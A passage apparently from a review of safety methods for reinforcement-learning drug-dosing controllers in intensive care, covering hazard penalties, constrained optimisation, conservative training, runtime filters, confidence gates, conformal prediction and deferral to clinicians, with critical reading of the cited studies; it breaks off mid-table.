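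The team listed 19 possible causes just for a sudden change of dose. Only five concern the design or training of the learned model, so perfect training would leave most of the causes in place. The others include a kinked line, a failed pump, another patient's test results and a doctor who accepts bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it.

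Jia and colleagues also wrote safety requirements for the model, the main one being that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They judged that the redesigned policy met this requirement, with large jumps in dose in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for clinicians. That judgement seems generous, and a numerical limit set before the test would have made it more convincing.

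### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

The York and Imperial groups then examined the AI Clinician itself. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had identified the system's lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues used expert opinion and the literature to define four such decisions. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

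| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Treatment counted as unsafe | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low pressure left untreated | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
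| Fluid withheld | Mean blood pressure 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | Mean blood pressure 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

No exact pressure separates safe from unsafe, so the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. For three of the hazards, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians made. The difference was not statistically significant for withheld fluid, by far the rarest situation.

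Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe decision in the training records. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%). The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929 (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than clinicians made but only 6% fewer than the original recommended.

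The controller's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the clinicians' estimated value was 0. Part of this fall is automatic, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. Festor and colleagues concluded that the expected trade-off between performance and safety was not really apparent. The estimates are weak evidence for that conclusion. If survival still earned +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care.

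It is also unclear whether fewer unsafe decisions would have meant less harm. The team did not compare patient outcomes after safe and unsafe treatment. Patients whose low pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise, so some clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. Doctors may also deliberately raise the pressure after some brain haemorrhages. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but acknowledged that some probably remained.

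The more important result for this approach is the number of unsafe recommendations that remained after retraining. The hazard came from a lack of hard rules, but the retraining added a penalty, which discourages unsafe decisions but does not rule them out. The AI Clinician also sorts patients into groups. If the retrained version used the same groups, a patient with a pressure of 54 and another with 58 could have received the same recommendation, and the policy could not have applied the rule exactly.

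### Constrained optimisation

A penalty of 30 points has no clinical meaning, so developers have to guess at a suitable size. With constrained optimisation, they set a limit on harm instead. They first define a cost, such as one unit for every hour in which a patient's oxygen saturation is below 92%, and then decide how much of it they will accept per patient on average. The algorithm solves the problem

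maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

A common way to solve this is Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

J_r(π) − λ · ( J_c(π) − d ).

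After each round, the algorithm updates the weight by the rule λ ← max( 0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − d) ), where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 2 hours of low oxygen per patient, λ is 1.0 and η is 0.1. If the current policy averages 5 hours, λ rises to 1.3, and low oxygen is penalized more heavily in the next round. If the next policy averages 3 hours, λ rises again, to 1.4. Once the average is below 2 hours, λ starts to fall. Because the algorithm finds the size of the penalty, clinicians can discuss the limit in hours.

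In offline learning, J_r and J_c are estimated from past records or from a patient model fitted to those records, so a policy can meet the limit in training but exceed it on real patients.

### Pessimism about rarely used doses

Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of a dose when the records contain few examples of it. This guards against choosing a rare dose that looks best only by luck.

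A widely used version, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds this term to the usual training loss for each state s:

α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the doses clinicians gave ].

The first part is large when any dose has a high value, and the second is large when the doses clinicians gave have high values. Training reduces the difference between them, which lowers the values of rare doses relative to common ones. α sets how strong this effect is.

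Suppose in some state a rare dose has an estimated value of 5 and a common dose has a value of 4, and clinicians gave the rare dose 1% of the time and the common dose 99%. The slope of the term with respect to each dose's value is exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q, minus the share of clinicians who gave that dose. This is 0.73 − 0.01 = 0.72 for the rare dose and 0.27 − 0.99 = −0.72 for the common one. Training moves each value against its slope, so the rare dose's value falls and the common dose's value rises until the ordinary error term balances this effect.

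Pessimism can steer a policy away from better treatments as well as dangerous ones. A dose may be rare because it is dangerous or because few clinicians have tried it. The stronger the pessimism, the more the policy repeats current practice, including its mistakes.

It also leaves a gap that *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) aims to close. A series of ordinary doses can put a patient in an unusual state. Half a litre of fluid in four hours is a common dose, but eighteen such doses in a row come to nine litres in three days. Few records may show what happens to a patient in that state, so the policy's estimates there are unreliable even though each dose was common.

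The method first fits a model that predicts how a patient will change after each dose. It then trains a classifier, called a guardian, to recognise combinations of patient state and dose that the records cover. Finally, it optimises the policy with a limit on how often the policy leaves the covered region. Further limits apply to oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

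Yan and colleagues tested the method on records of 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis. They estimated mortality at 1.38% under the learned policy and 6.32% under standard care, a reduction of 78%. These are projections from past records, and no patient received the policy's treatment. The comparison with and without the guardian is more informative. The constrained algorithm almost never agreed with clinicians without the guardian, but agreed 55% of the time with it. Adding the guardian to CQL raised agreement from 79% to 91%, but also raised estimated mortality slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

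The team also proved that a policy that meets the limits will, with high probability, stay within the region covered by the records for a set number of steps. The proof assumes a particular polynomial classifier, while the experiments used a kernel-based approximation. The covered region also reflects only past practice, so the separate limits on oxygen and urine are needed.

### Smaller sets of actions

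The fourth method rules out large dose changes before training begins. In the AI Clinician, an action is a dose level, and any level can follow any other. If an action is instead a change in dose, developers can limit the size of the changes available to the policy.

In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to adjust norepinephrine and to turn a second vasopressor, vasopressin, on or off. In one version, the policy could change the norepinephrine dose only by −0.10, −0.05, 0, +0.05 or +0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute at each step. The researchers included the current dose in the state so the policy could learn how far it was from any other dose. From 0.10, it could reach 0.20 in one step but needed at least three to reach 0.40.

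This method's advantage over the other three is that the limit holds at every step and for every patient, whatever the algorithm has learned, as long as the software adds the change to the dose the pump is actually delivering. In effect, the policy trains under a step limit from the start.

Small steps do not guarantee sensible treatment, however. When Zou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.20, the policy recommended vasopressin 97% of the time, compared with 39% for clinicians. With a limit of 0.10, it did so only 12% of the time. Both versions matched clinicians' norepinephrine decisions in at most 18% of cases. The design limits how fast the dose of one drug changes, but the policy can still move toward the wrong dose or misuse the other drug.

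The evidence of benefit is also indirect. Zou and colleagues report more than three times the improvement in expected reward, but this compares fixed dose bins with continuous dosing. The comparison did not include the directional version, and they ran it with the pessimism term switched off. In a separate evaluation, the directional version with larger steps scored best among the designs tested. All of these figures are estimates from two databases of past patients.

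### Safety between clinical checks

The methods described so far apply their constraints at fixed decision points, which for the AI Clinician are four hours apart. A patient can be within the limits at 8:00 and 12:00 but in danger at 10:00. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the policy choose both the treatment and the time of the next check, with a maximum number of checks.

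At each check, the patient must be far enough inside the limit to stay safe until the next check. For example, suppose the limit for lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, is 8.5 mmol/L, and that lactate could rise by at most 0.5 an hour. If the next check is in four hours, lactate must be no higher than 6.5 now. If the next check is in one hour, it can be as high as 8.0. A patient close to the limit therefore needs an earlier check or a different treatment.

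The rise cannot be known exactly, so the method uses a probability. The theory allows a risk of about 0.3% at each of eight checks (0.05 divided by 16) to keep the total risk of leaving the safe region below 5%.

In the experiments, a constrained policy that could choose when to make its eight checks kept every simulated course of treatment safe. The same algorithm kept only 0.6% of courses safe when the checks were evenly spaced. Two unconstrained algorithms that chose their own timing kept 25.8% and 3.2% safe, so free timing was not enough without constraints.

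These striking differences come from a simulator of one representative patient, and the main safety measure counts only what happens after a certain time. The comparison method also fails more than 99% of the time, so it is not a demanding baseline. In practice, Wang and colleagues used a constant safety margin because a margin that varied with the interval made training unstable. They present the results mainly as a test of the control method, not of learning from incomplete hospital records.

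### What a trained constraint can miss

Constrained optimisation usually limits average harm, so a policy can stay within the limit while severely harming a small group of patients. If the limit is one serious event per hundred patients, a policy that causes 100 such events in 10,000 patients meets it. It would still meet the limit if all 100 events happened among 500 patients with a rare heart condition, harming one in five of them.

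Averages also hide differences in severity. If the limit is an average of 2 hours of low oxygen per patient, every patient could have 2 hours, or 98 patients could have none and 2 could have 100 hours each.

Developers can set separate limits for different groups, or a much lower limit for everyone, but they need enough data to tell whether a policy meets these limits. At a rate of one event in 10,000 patients, the 18,923 stays that Yan and colleagues used would contain about two events. That is too few to estimate how a new policy would affect such a rare harm, but a range limit on a pump does not require that estimate.

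Training can also fail to meet the constraint at all. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents as general practitioners, using 2,428 cases based on real consultations. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. A missed referral counts as a safety failure.

Before training on these constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but it missed 67.2% of required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, largely because it referred so many patients, including 71.8% of those a general practitioner could have treated.

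Chen and colleagues also trained an agent with constrained optimisation. They expected simple penalties to work badly because a large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh the penalty. The constrained version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they describe it as still "far from clinically acceptable safety". This is only indirect evidence about dosing, because an agent that talks to patients is very different from a controller that sets a drug rate. But it shows that writing a constraint into the training objective does not ensure that the finished policy obeys it.

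A policy that satisfied its constraints in testing can still respond wrongly to a false sensor reading. When the manufacturer retrains the policy, testers have to collect all the evidence about its behaviour again.

### Combining training with outside limits

Supporters of training can accept these objections and reply that the two approaches can be combined. Training can produce a policy that rarely selects unsafe actions, and a supervisor can block those that remain. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested this combination on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from hospital records. They took four constraints from the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care.

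In the first stage, a policy trained with Lagrangian optimisation violated the constraints 22.88% of the time, the lowest rate among the methods compared, and had a survival rate of 78.4%. The second stage added a runtime filter that checks each action against the guidelines before it takes effect. Violations fell to 0.41%, and the filter changed around 21% of the policy's decisions.

On the simulator, then, enforcing the rules depended mostly on the filter. Constrained training was better than the alternatives, but it still left more than one violation in every five decisions. A filter that changes a fifth of all decisions also brings back the original problem, because the policy plans for treatments that the patient does not get.

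Each of the four hazards in the York and Imperial study is a short rule about the patient's readings and the dose. A supervisor with these rules would have blocked all 18,929 unsafe recommendations that remained after retraining, if the readings were correct. It would also have blocked treatment that a doctor had good reasons to give, such as a high dose after a brain haemorrhage, so clinicians would need a way to make exceptions.

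Yan and colleagues describe real-time correction as infeasible in medical treatment. That is too strong as a general claim, because automated insulin systems already check and limit doses every few minutes. Correction is harder in sepsis, where blocking a dose can be as dangerous as giving too much. This makes careful choice of the substitute dose important, but it does not rule out a filter.

The best way to combine the two approaches is probably to include the supervisor in training. The simulator or patient model would apply the same limits as the real device, so a request to raise a patient's dose from 0.10 to 0.40 would produce 0.15 in training as well. The algorithm would then learn the value of the dose that patients actually receive. Developers could also test the policy by checking the supervisor's record of how often it changed the policy's decisions. If the supervisor has to change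 a fifth of them, the policy has not learned to work within the limits.

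## The case for acting only when the model is confident

A step limit or a trained constraint applies equally to every patient. A controller that may raise norepinephrine to 0.50 can do so whether the patient resembles thousands in its records or none. Some researchers would instead let the controller's authority vary with its confidence. Under a confidence gate, the controller acts when a measure of its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise defers to a clinician.

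A gate can in principle stop harmful doses that fall within a range limit, but only if the records give little support for the dose in that patient and the uncertainty measure reflects this.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train several networks on the same records, each from a different random starting point, and compare their estimates. Such a group is an ensemble. Where records are plentiful, the networks tend to reach similar values. Where records are sparse, each network fills the gap in its own way and the values spread out. A common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation σ divided by the size of the mean μ:

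CV = σ / |μ|.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of a proposed dose at 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.63. The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is about 0.014, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is about 0.02. For another patient, the five values are 0.30, 0.55, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. The mean is also 0.62, but the standard deviation is 0.18 and the CV is about 0.29. A controller that used only the mean would treat the two patients alike, whereas one with a CV threshold of 0.10 gives the first dose and defers the second.

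Adding 10 to every value changes none of the policy's choices, but it cuts the second CV from 0.29 to 0.017, and the dose then passes. On the AI Clinician's scale, a patient with a 50% chance of survival has a value near zero, so even slight disagreement gives a very large CV. The CV also doesn't measure how doses compare with each other. If all five networks rank dose A above dose B, their disagreement about how ill the patient is may not matter. Developers could avoid both problems by measuring the spread of the difference in value between the best dose and the next best.

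*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a treatment policy that keeps learning during use and has a gate based on the coefficient of variation (CV). Five networks each estimate the value of each of five treatments. The software requests an expert's input if the largest CV among the treatments exceeds about 0.203, which is equivalent to the paper's threshold of 0.2 after applying the tanh function. Because the gate uses the largest CV, disagreement about a treatment the policy would never choose can also trigger a request. A separate rule-based check covers vital signs, dose bounds and drug conflicts before any treatment takes effect.

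The team tested the system only in a synthetic simulator, with ten features per patient. After 1,000 steps, they made the incoming patients up to 22 years older. The system requested expert input at 13.05% of steps, compared with 13.7% to 20.8% for four other algorithms under the same checks. All five methods had a perfect safety score, meaning they passed the rule-based check, so the experiment cannot show that the gate made treatment safer. The request rate is given only for the whole run, so it is also unclear whether requests rose when the older patients arrived. The software sends uncertain cases to the expert in batches, mainly to improve later training, whereas a bedside gate would need an answer before the next dose.

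### Distance from the training data

A gate can also measure how different a patient is from those in the training records, which is called out-of-distribution detection. In a simple version, developers put all measurements on a common scale and calculate the distance from each training patient to the nearest others. They then set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those distances. The gate will defer about 1% of patients who resemble the training group and, if it works, a much larger share of those who do not.

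Acting only when the model is confident can be done one patient at a time, which matters at the bedside. Most methods for correcting distribution shift need a sample from the new hospital. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), the options for a single new patient are anomaly detection or a model whose outputs reflect uncertainty.

The best-developed clinical example is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis but does not choose treatment. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it compares each patient with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the patient does not resemble either group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score. The cause may be an unusual patient, a data error or too many missing tests.

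The team trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from two American medical centres. The model labelled roughly 20% of time windows in patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% in patients with it. On intensive care patients from the second centre, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The two models differ in other ways too, so the gate may not account for the whole improvement.

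*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) later compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports the result as a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the gate from the effects of the alerts themselves or of other changes over the period.

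Distance from the training data can overstate or understate the model's uncertainty. A patient may be unusual in a way that has no bearing on the dose, or ordinary in every recorded variable while taking a new drug that the records do not include. Distance also misses conflicting evidence, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes from an absence of evidence. If half of a large group of similar patients improved on a dose and half got worse, a new patient like them is close to the training data and five networks may all predict even odds, so both gates would let the controller act.

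### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. When the evidence conflicts, the set contains several answers, and the gate can defer. For example, *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a sepsis mortality model that flags patients for clinician review when the set contains both survival and death.

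The usual method needs n calibration cases that developers kept out of training. For each one, they calculate a score s that is high when the model gave the true answer a low probability:

s(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x).

They choose an error rate α and take as the threshold τ the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. For a new patient, the set C(x) contains every answer with a score of at most τ. The guarantee is

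P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives three doses probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for a patient, the set contains the first two and a strict gate defers. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains only the first dose and the controller acts.

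Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for any model, however poor, because a poor model gets larger prediction sets. This is a considerable advantage over a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026), a model's own ranges for length of hospital stay contained the true figure for only 14.1% of patients. A version with conformal prediction reached 94.3%.

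The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A new hospital or repeated measurements can break this assumption. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* explains that several recordings from one person are not independent, so treating them as separate cases often makes coverage look better than it is.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how weak it can be for a minority. If a share π of patients have some event, coverage among those patients need only be

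1 − α/π,

or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.10 and an event in 22.8% of patients, the guaranteed coverage for them is only 56%. For a complication that affects 5% of patients, it is zero. The method could miss every one of them and still meet its 90% target.

### Conformal ventilator settings

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) applies the method to a learned controller, ConformalDQN, which recommends one of 343 combinations of breath size, oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. One network estimates the value of each combination, and another estimates the probability that clinicians would choose it. ConformalDQN discards combinations below a minimum probability set by conformal calibration, then recommends the remaining one with the highest value.

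The ConformalDQN team used the records of 29,270 ventilated patients in Boston to make off-policy estimates of 90-day survival. The estimates were 83.9% under ConformalDQN, 81.7% under DeepVent and 74.9% under clinicians' treatment. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepVent, a policy that relies on pessimism about rare settings.

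The conformal set here covers the setting that clinicians would have chosen, so, like pessimistic training, it can preserve their mistakes. The calibration data are 23,605 time windows from 2,927 patients, about eight each, so the problem with repeated recordings applies. Exchangeability can also fail once the controller chooses the settings, because patients may then reach conditions that were rare under clinicians' treatment.

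ConformalDQN's most serious flaw is its rule for an empty set. If clinicians' choices are spread over thirty settings at about 3% each and the minimum probability is 5%, no setting qualifies, and ConformalDQN then picks the highest-valued of all 343. This removes the filter where the evidence is thinnest, which is where a gate should be most restrictive. Deferring whenever the set is empty would easily fix the problem.

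Eghbali and colleagues also tested ConformalDQN on unusual patients, those with any initial measurement in the top or bottom 1%. Its values stayed below the highest score a patient could earn, while a standard network's did not. This rules out impossibly high values, but a value below the maximum can still be wrong.

### Learning to defer

When a model is uncertain about a patient whom clinicians find just as difficult, deferring to them gains little. A method called learning to defer trains the software to hand over the cases that a clinician handles better. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use samples of the expert's decisions to train a predictor together with a second component that decides when to defer.

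*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the cost for a numerical prediction. If Y is the true value, h the software's prediction, M the expert's answer and β a fee for consulting the expert, then

cost = (Y − h)² if the software answers, and (Y − M)² + β if the expert does.

Suppose the software's expected squared error is 9, the clinician's is 4, and the penalty for deferring is 2. The software should defer, because the clinician's error plus the penalty is 6, which is less than 9. If the clinician is busy and the penalty is 6, the total is 10 and the software should answer. If the software's expected squared error is 16 and the clinician's is 25, the software should answer whatever the penalty, though a confidence gate might well defer such an uncertain case.

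Applying this to treatment is harder because records show only what happened after the dose the patient received. Antibiotics can be an exception. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) uses a setting where researchers can score every available choice. Its policy can defer to the doctor as one more action, which earns the reward of the doctor's actual choice plus a small bonus λ, so a larger λ leads to more deferral. At deferral rates above 40%, the gap between the policy's performance and that of clinicians widened, which fits the aim of having the policy decide only the cases where doctors are especially likely to choose an ineffective drug.

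Doses given over time raise a further question, because a late handover may come after the damage. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Their method draws many plausible models of the patient from the data. In each model it compares the long-term value V of the two options, and it defers if

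P( V(controller acts now) < V(clinician acts now) − c ) > τ,

where c is the cost of a deferral and τ is here a threshold on the probability. If 70 of 100 models favour the clinician by more than c and τ is 0.5, the controller defers.

| Test | Learned policy alone | Clinician policy alone | Combination | Decisions deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
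| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, subtype M | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

Higher values are better, and the combination did best in all three tests, although its lead over the clinician policy in the first HIV test is within the margin of error. The results support the idea that early, selective deferral can do better than either policy alone, but no actual doctor received a deferred case. The "clinician" was another algorithm in the diabetes test and a standard therapy in the HIV tests.

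Joshi and colleagues also broke down the uncertainty at the first deferral for one simulated diabetes patient. Uncertainty about the model made up 1% of the variance, and the rest came from randomness in how the patient might respond. A gate based on disagreement among networks mainly measures the 1%. Model uncertainty still matters, though, because a version that ignored it scored 9.3 instead of 14.8 in the first HIV test.

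These methods usually assume that clinicians' performance does not change. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) explicitly assumes that the human does not learn. In a real unit, staff gain experience, change shifts and may lose practice at routine dosing, so a model of when they do better than the controller will go out of date.

### Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

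A confidence gate is most useful when patients differ from those in the training data, but that is also when its confidence measure is least reliable. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney disease models met a conformal target of 90% coverage on patients from the original dataset. On a small intensive care dataset, coverage fell by 57 to 76 percentage points, to between 21% and 25%. This was a deliberate stress test on very different patients, so it doesn't show how far coverage usually falls.

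Sepsis data show the same problem. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that use patterns of gene activity to predict death in four patient groups, leaving one group out of training each time. Coverage varied substantially between groups, even for models that ranked patients well. It returned to near 90% when the researchers calibrated on patients from the left-out group.

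Uncertainty measures can remain partly useful even when a model's accuracy collapses. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images that software had to divide into regions. Accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the measure of how well uncertainty identified wrong pixels, where 0.5 is chance, fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. This had limited practical value because most pixels were now wrong, so deferring the most uncertain ones still left many errors. Removing all the errors would have meant deferring most of the image, and the equivalent in a hospital would be to switch the controller off for everyone.

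Li and colleagues' main experiment is the most worrying for a gate that has to save staff time. They took a model that predicts death from lung cancer within 24 months and applied it to 123 patients at another site, 28 of whom had died. Patients whose conformal set contained only survival needed no review. At first every patient went to review. After the team adjusted the model to the new site's lower death rate, the review rate fell to 42.5% and overall coverage stayed at 91%. But on average 39% of the patients who died received no review.

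Separate thresholds for deaths and survivals cut that figure to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. The calibration group was too small for a better result. At α = 0.10, a separate threshold for deaths needs at least nine deaths in the calibration data. At this site's death rate, about 60 patients would give a 95% chance of including that many. For an event that affects 2% of patients, it would take 450 patients to include nine cases on average. Local calibration therefore remedies shift, but slowly when the harm is rare, and hospitals may also have to wait months for the outcomes.

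### Confident errors

Networks trained on the same records can agree because they share a mistake. If a database lists norepinephrine in the wrong units, five networks trained on it will all learn wrong doses, and a confidence check based on their agreement will let those doses through.

Hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome, can also make the networks confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a drug has no effect, but doctors withhold it from dying patients for reasons the records omit. If 10% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients die, every network estimates that the drug reduces deaths by 20 percentage points. The standard error of this estimate is about 5.5 points with 100 patients in each group and 0.55 points with 10,000, so more data of the same kind makes the networks more confident in a benefit that does not exist.

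Researchers can separately allow for unrecorded factors by assuming that these changed the odds of treatment by at most some factor Λ, then calculating the range of effects compatible with that assumption. An estimated benefit of 3 to 7 points might widen to −2 to 12. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes deferring whenever the range includes zero. In its test, researchers hid one variable from the models. Deferring on ordinary model uncertainty reduced errors moderately, but every source of ignorance mattered, including confounding. *B-Learner* (2023) uses the same rule with a newer estimator, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) builds the allowance into methods that learn when to defer.

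This is the right kind of correction, but clinicians and statisticians cannot estimate Λ from the records, so they have to judge how strongly unrecorded reasons affected treatment. If they choose a small value, the gate still lets the controller act for the AI Clinician's futile-care patients, but if they choose a very large one, nearly every range includes zero and the controller hardly ever acts.

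### Which patients the gate defers, and how often

Severely ill patients tend to have extreme readings, which are rare in the records, so a gate may defer the sickest patients most often. Eghbali and colleagues classed about 20% of ventilated patients as unusual. COMPOSER avoided this pattern, rejecting septic windows less than half as often as other windows. Its developers had controlled the rejection rates for the two groups separately. Developers of a treatment policy could try the same approach if they knew which patients mattered most.

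Deferring difficult cases also makes the controller look more accurate. A controller that gets 2% of 900 routine decisions and 30% of 100 difficult ones wrong has an overall error rate of 4.8%. A gate that defers the difficult ones to clinicians reduces the controller's rate to 2%, but if clinicians also get 30% of those wrong, patients are no safer. Evaluators should therefore count outcomes for all patients, including those whose cases were deferred.

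Deferrals can also create a heavy workload. A unit with 20 patients and one decision per patient per hour has 480 decisions a day. If the gate defers 5% of them, staff get 24 requests a day.

| Share deferred | Requests per day | Staff time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24 | 2 hours |
| 13%, as in Qin and colleagues' simulator | 63 | 5.2 hours |
| 40%, as in the diabetes simulation | 192 | 16 hours |

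Requests may be harder to manage than an average of one an hour suggests, because they are unlikely to be spread evenly across patients or over time. An unusual patient remains unusual, so all 24 of a day's requests could concern one person. A new brand of monitor could make every patient look unfamiliar to the model on the same morning. If the model made a decision every five minutes, as in insulin delivery, a 5% request rate would produce 288 requests a day. The patient also needs a safe dose while each request is pending, and the benefit of asking depends on how well a hurried clinician judges the case.

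### Input checks and variable thresholds

Supporters of gates can address some of this by having the software check the inputs before estimating any uncertainty. If a blood test is twelve hours old or a pressure reading is physically impossible, the software can defer, and staff can tell from the reason what needs fixing. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one, but they suggest separating cases with a lot of missing data, for which staff could order further tests. An input check on a single sensor will not catch a false reading that looks plausible.

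More detailed statistical methods for handling missing data may add less than simple checks. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrated separately for patients with different patterns of missing data. This changed the prediction set for an average of 1% to 5% of patients in one American intensive care database and 5% to 9% in another, depending on the model.

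Another answer is to make the threshold depend on how easily staff can reverse the action. If p is the probability that a dose is wrong, H the harm of a wrong dose and c the cost of deferring, the controller should act when

p < c / H.

Suppose a deferral causes 1 unit of harm. A small norepinephrine increase that staff can reverse within minutes might cause 10 units if wrong, so the controller may act when the probability of being wrong is below 10%. A litre of fluid is hard to remove and might cause 50 units if wrong, so the limit is 2%. An insulin controller could likewise suspend delivery for 30 minutes on weak evidence but require strong evidence to add insulin.

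The formula also implies that a gate helps least when waiting is itself dangerous, as in sudden shock. If the penalty for deferring is 5 units instead of 1, the controller should raise the norepinephrine even when the dose has a 49% chance of being wrong. Joshi and colleagues recommend a smaller deferral penalty in critical care than in chronic care, so that the controller defers more readily. That makes sense if a clinician responds at once, as their method assumes, but it could be the wrong choice if the response takes twenty minutes.

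Hospitals can reduce the number of requests by adding an automatic second opinion. A San Diego team sends COMPOSER's most uncertain risk scores to a language model, which looks for other diagnoses that could explain the findings. A second model helps most when it uses information the first lacked. If it has the same records, it may repeat the first model's error.

All of these thresholds need maintenance. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a paper on software that advises on epilepsy drugs, recommends choosing the threshold before use, checking it as the patient mix changes and tying it to a clear procedure for reviewing deferred cases. Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases every week or month and updating the model when that share changes. A sudden rise would alert staff to a shift long before 90-day survival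 figures could. A steady share would be less informative, because confident errors do not raise it.

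## The case for clinician approval of each change

A confidence gate sends a clinician only the decisions that the controller is unsure about. Sabounchi and colleagues would send all of them.

The main argument for requiring clinicians to approve each change is that they know things that are missing from the patient's record, such as an agreement to stop treatment or a sensor that has slipped. They are also responsible for the treatment, and it is hard to hold someone responsible for a dose they had no chance to refuse.

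The case for approval depends on clinicians noticing and rejecting bad recommendations. Several experiments have tested whether they do, some with the same sepsis treatments that the AI Clinician recommends.

### Four forms of oversight

Approving each change is the most demanding of several ways to oversee a controller.

| Form | Example with norepinephrine (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | What it demands of the clinician |
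| --- | --- | --- |
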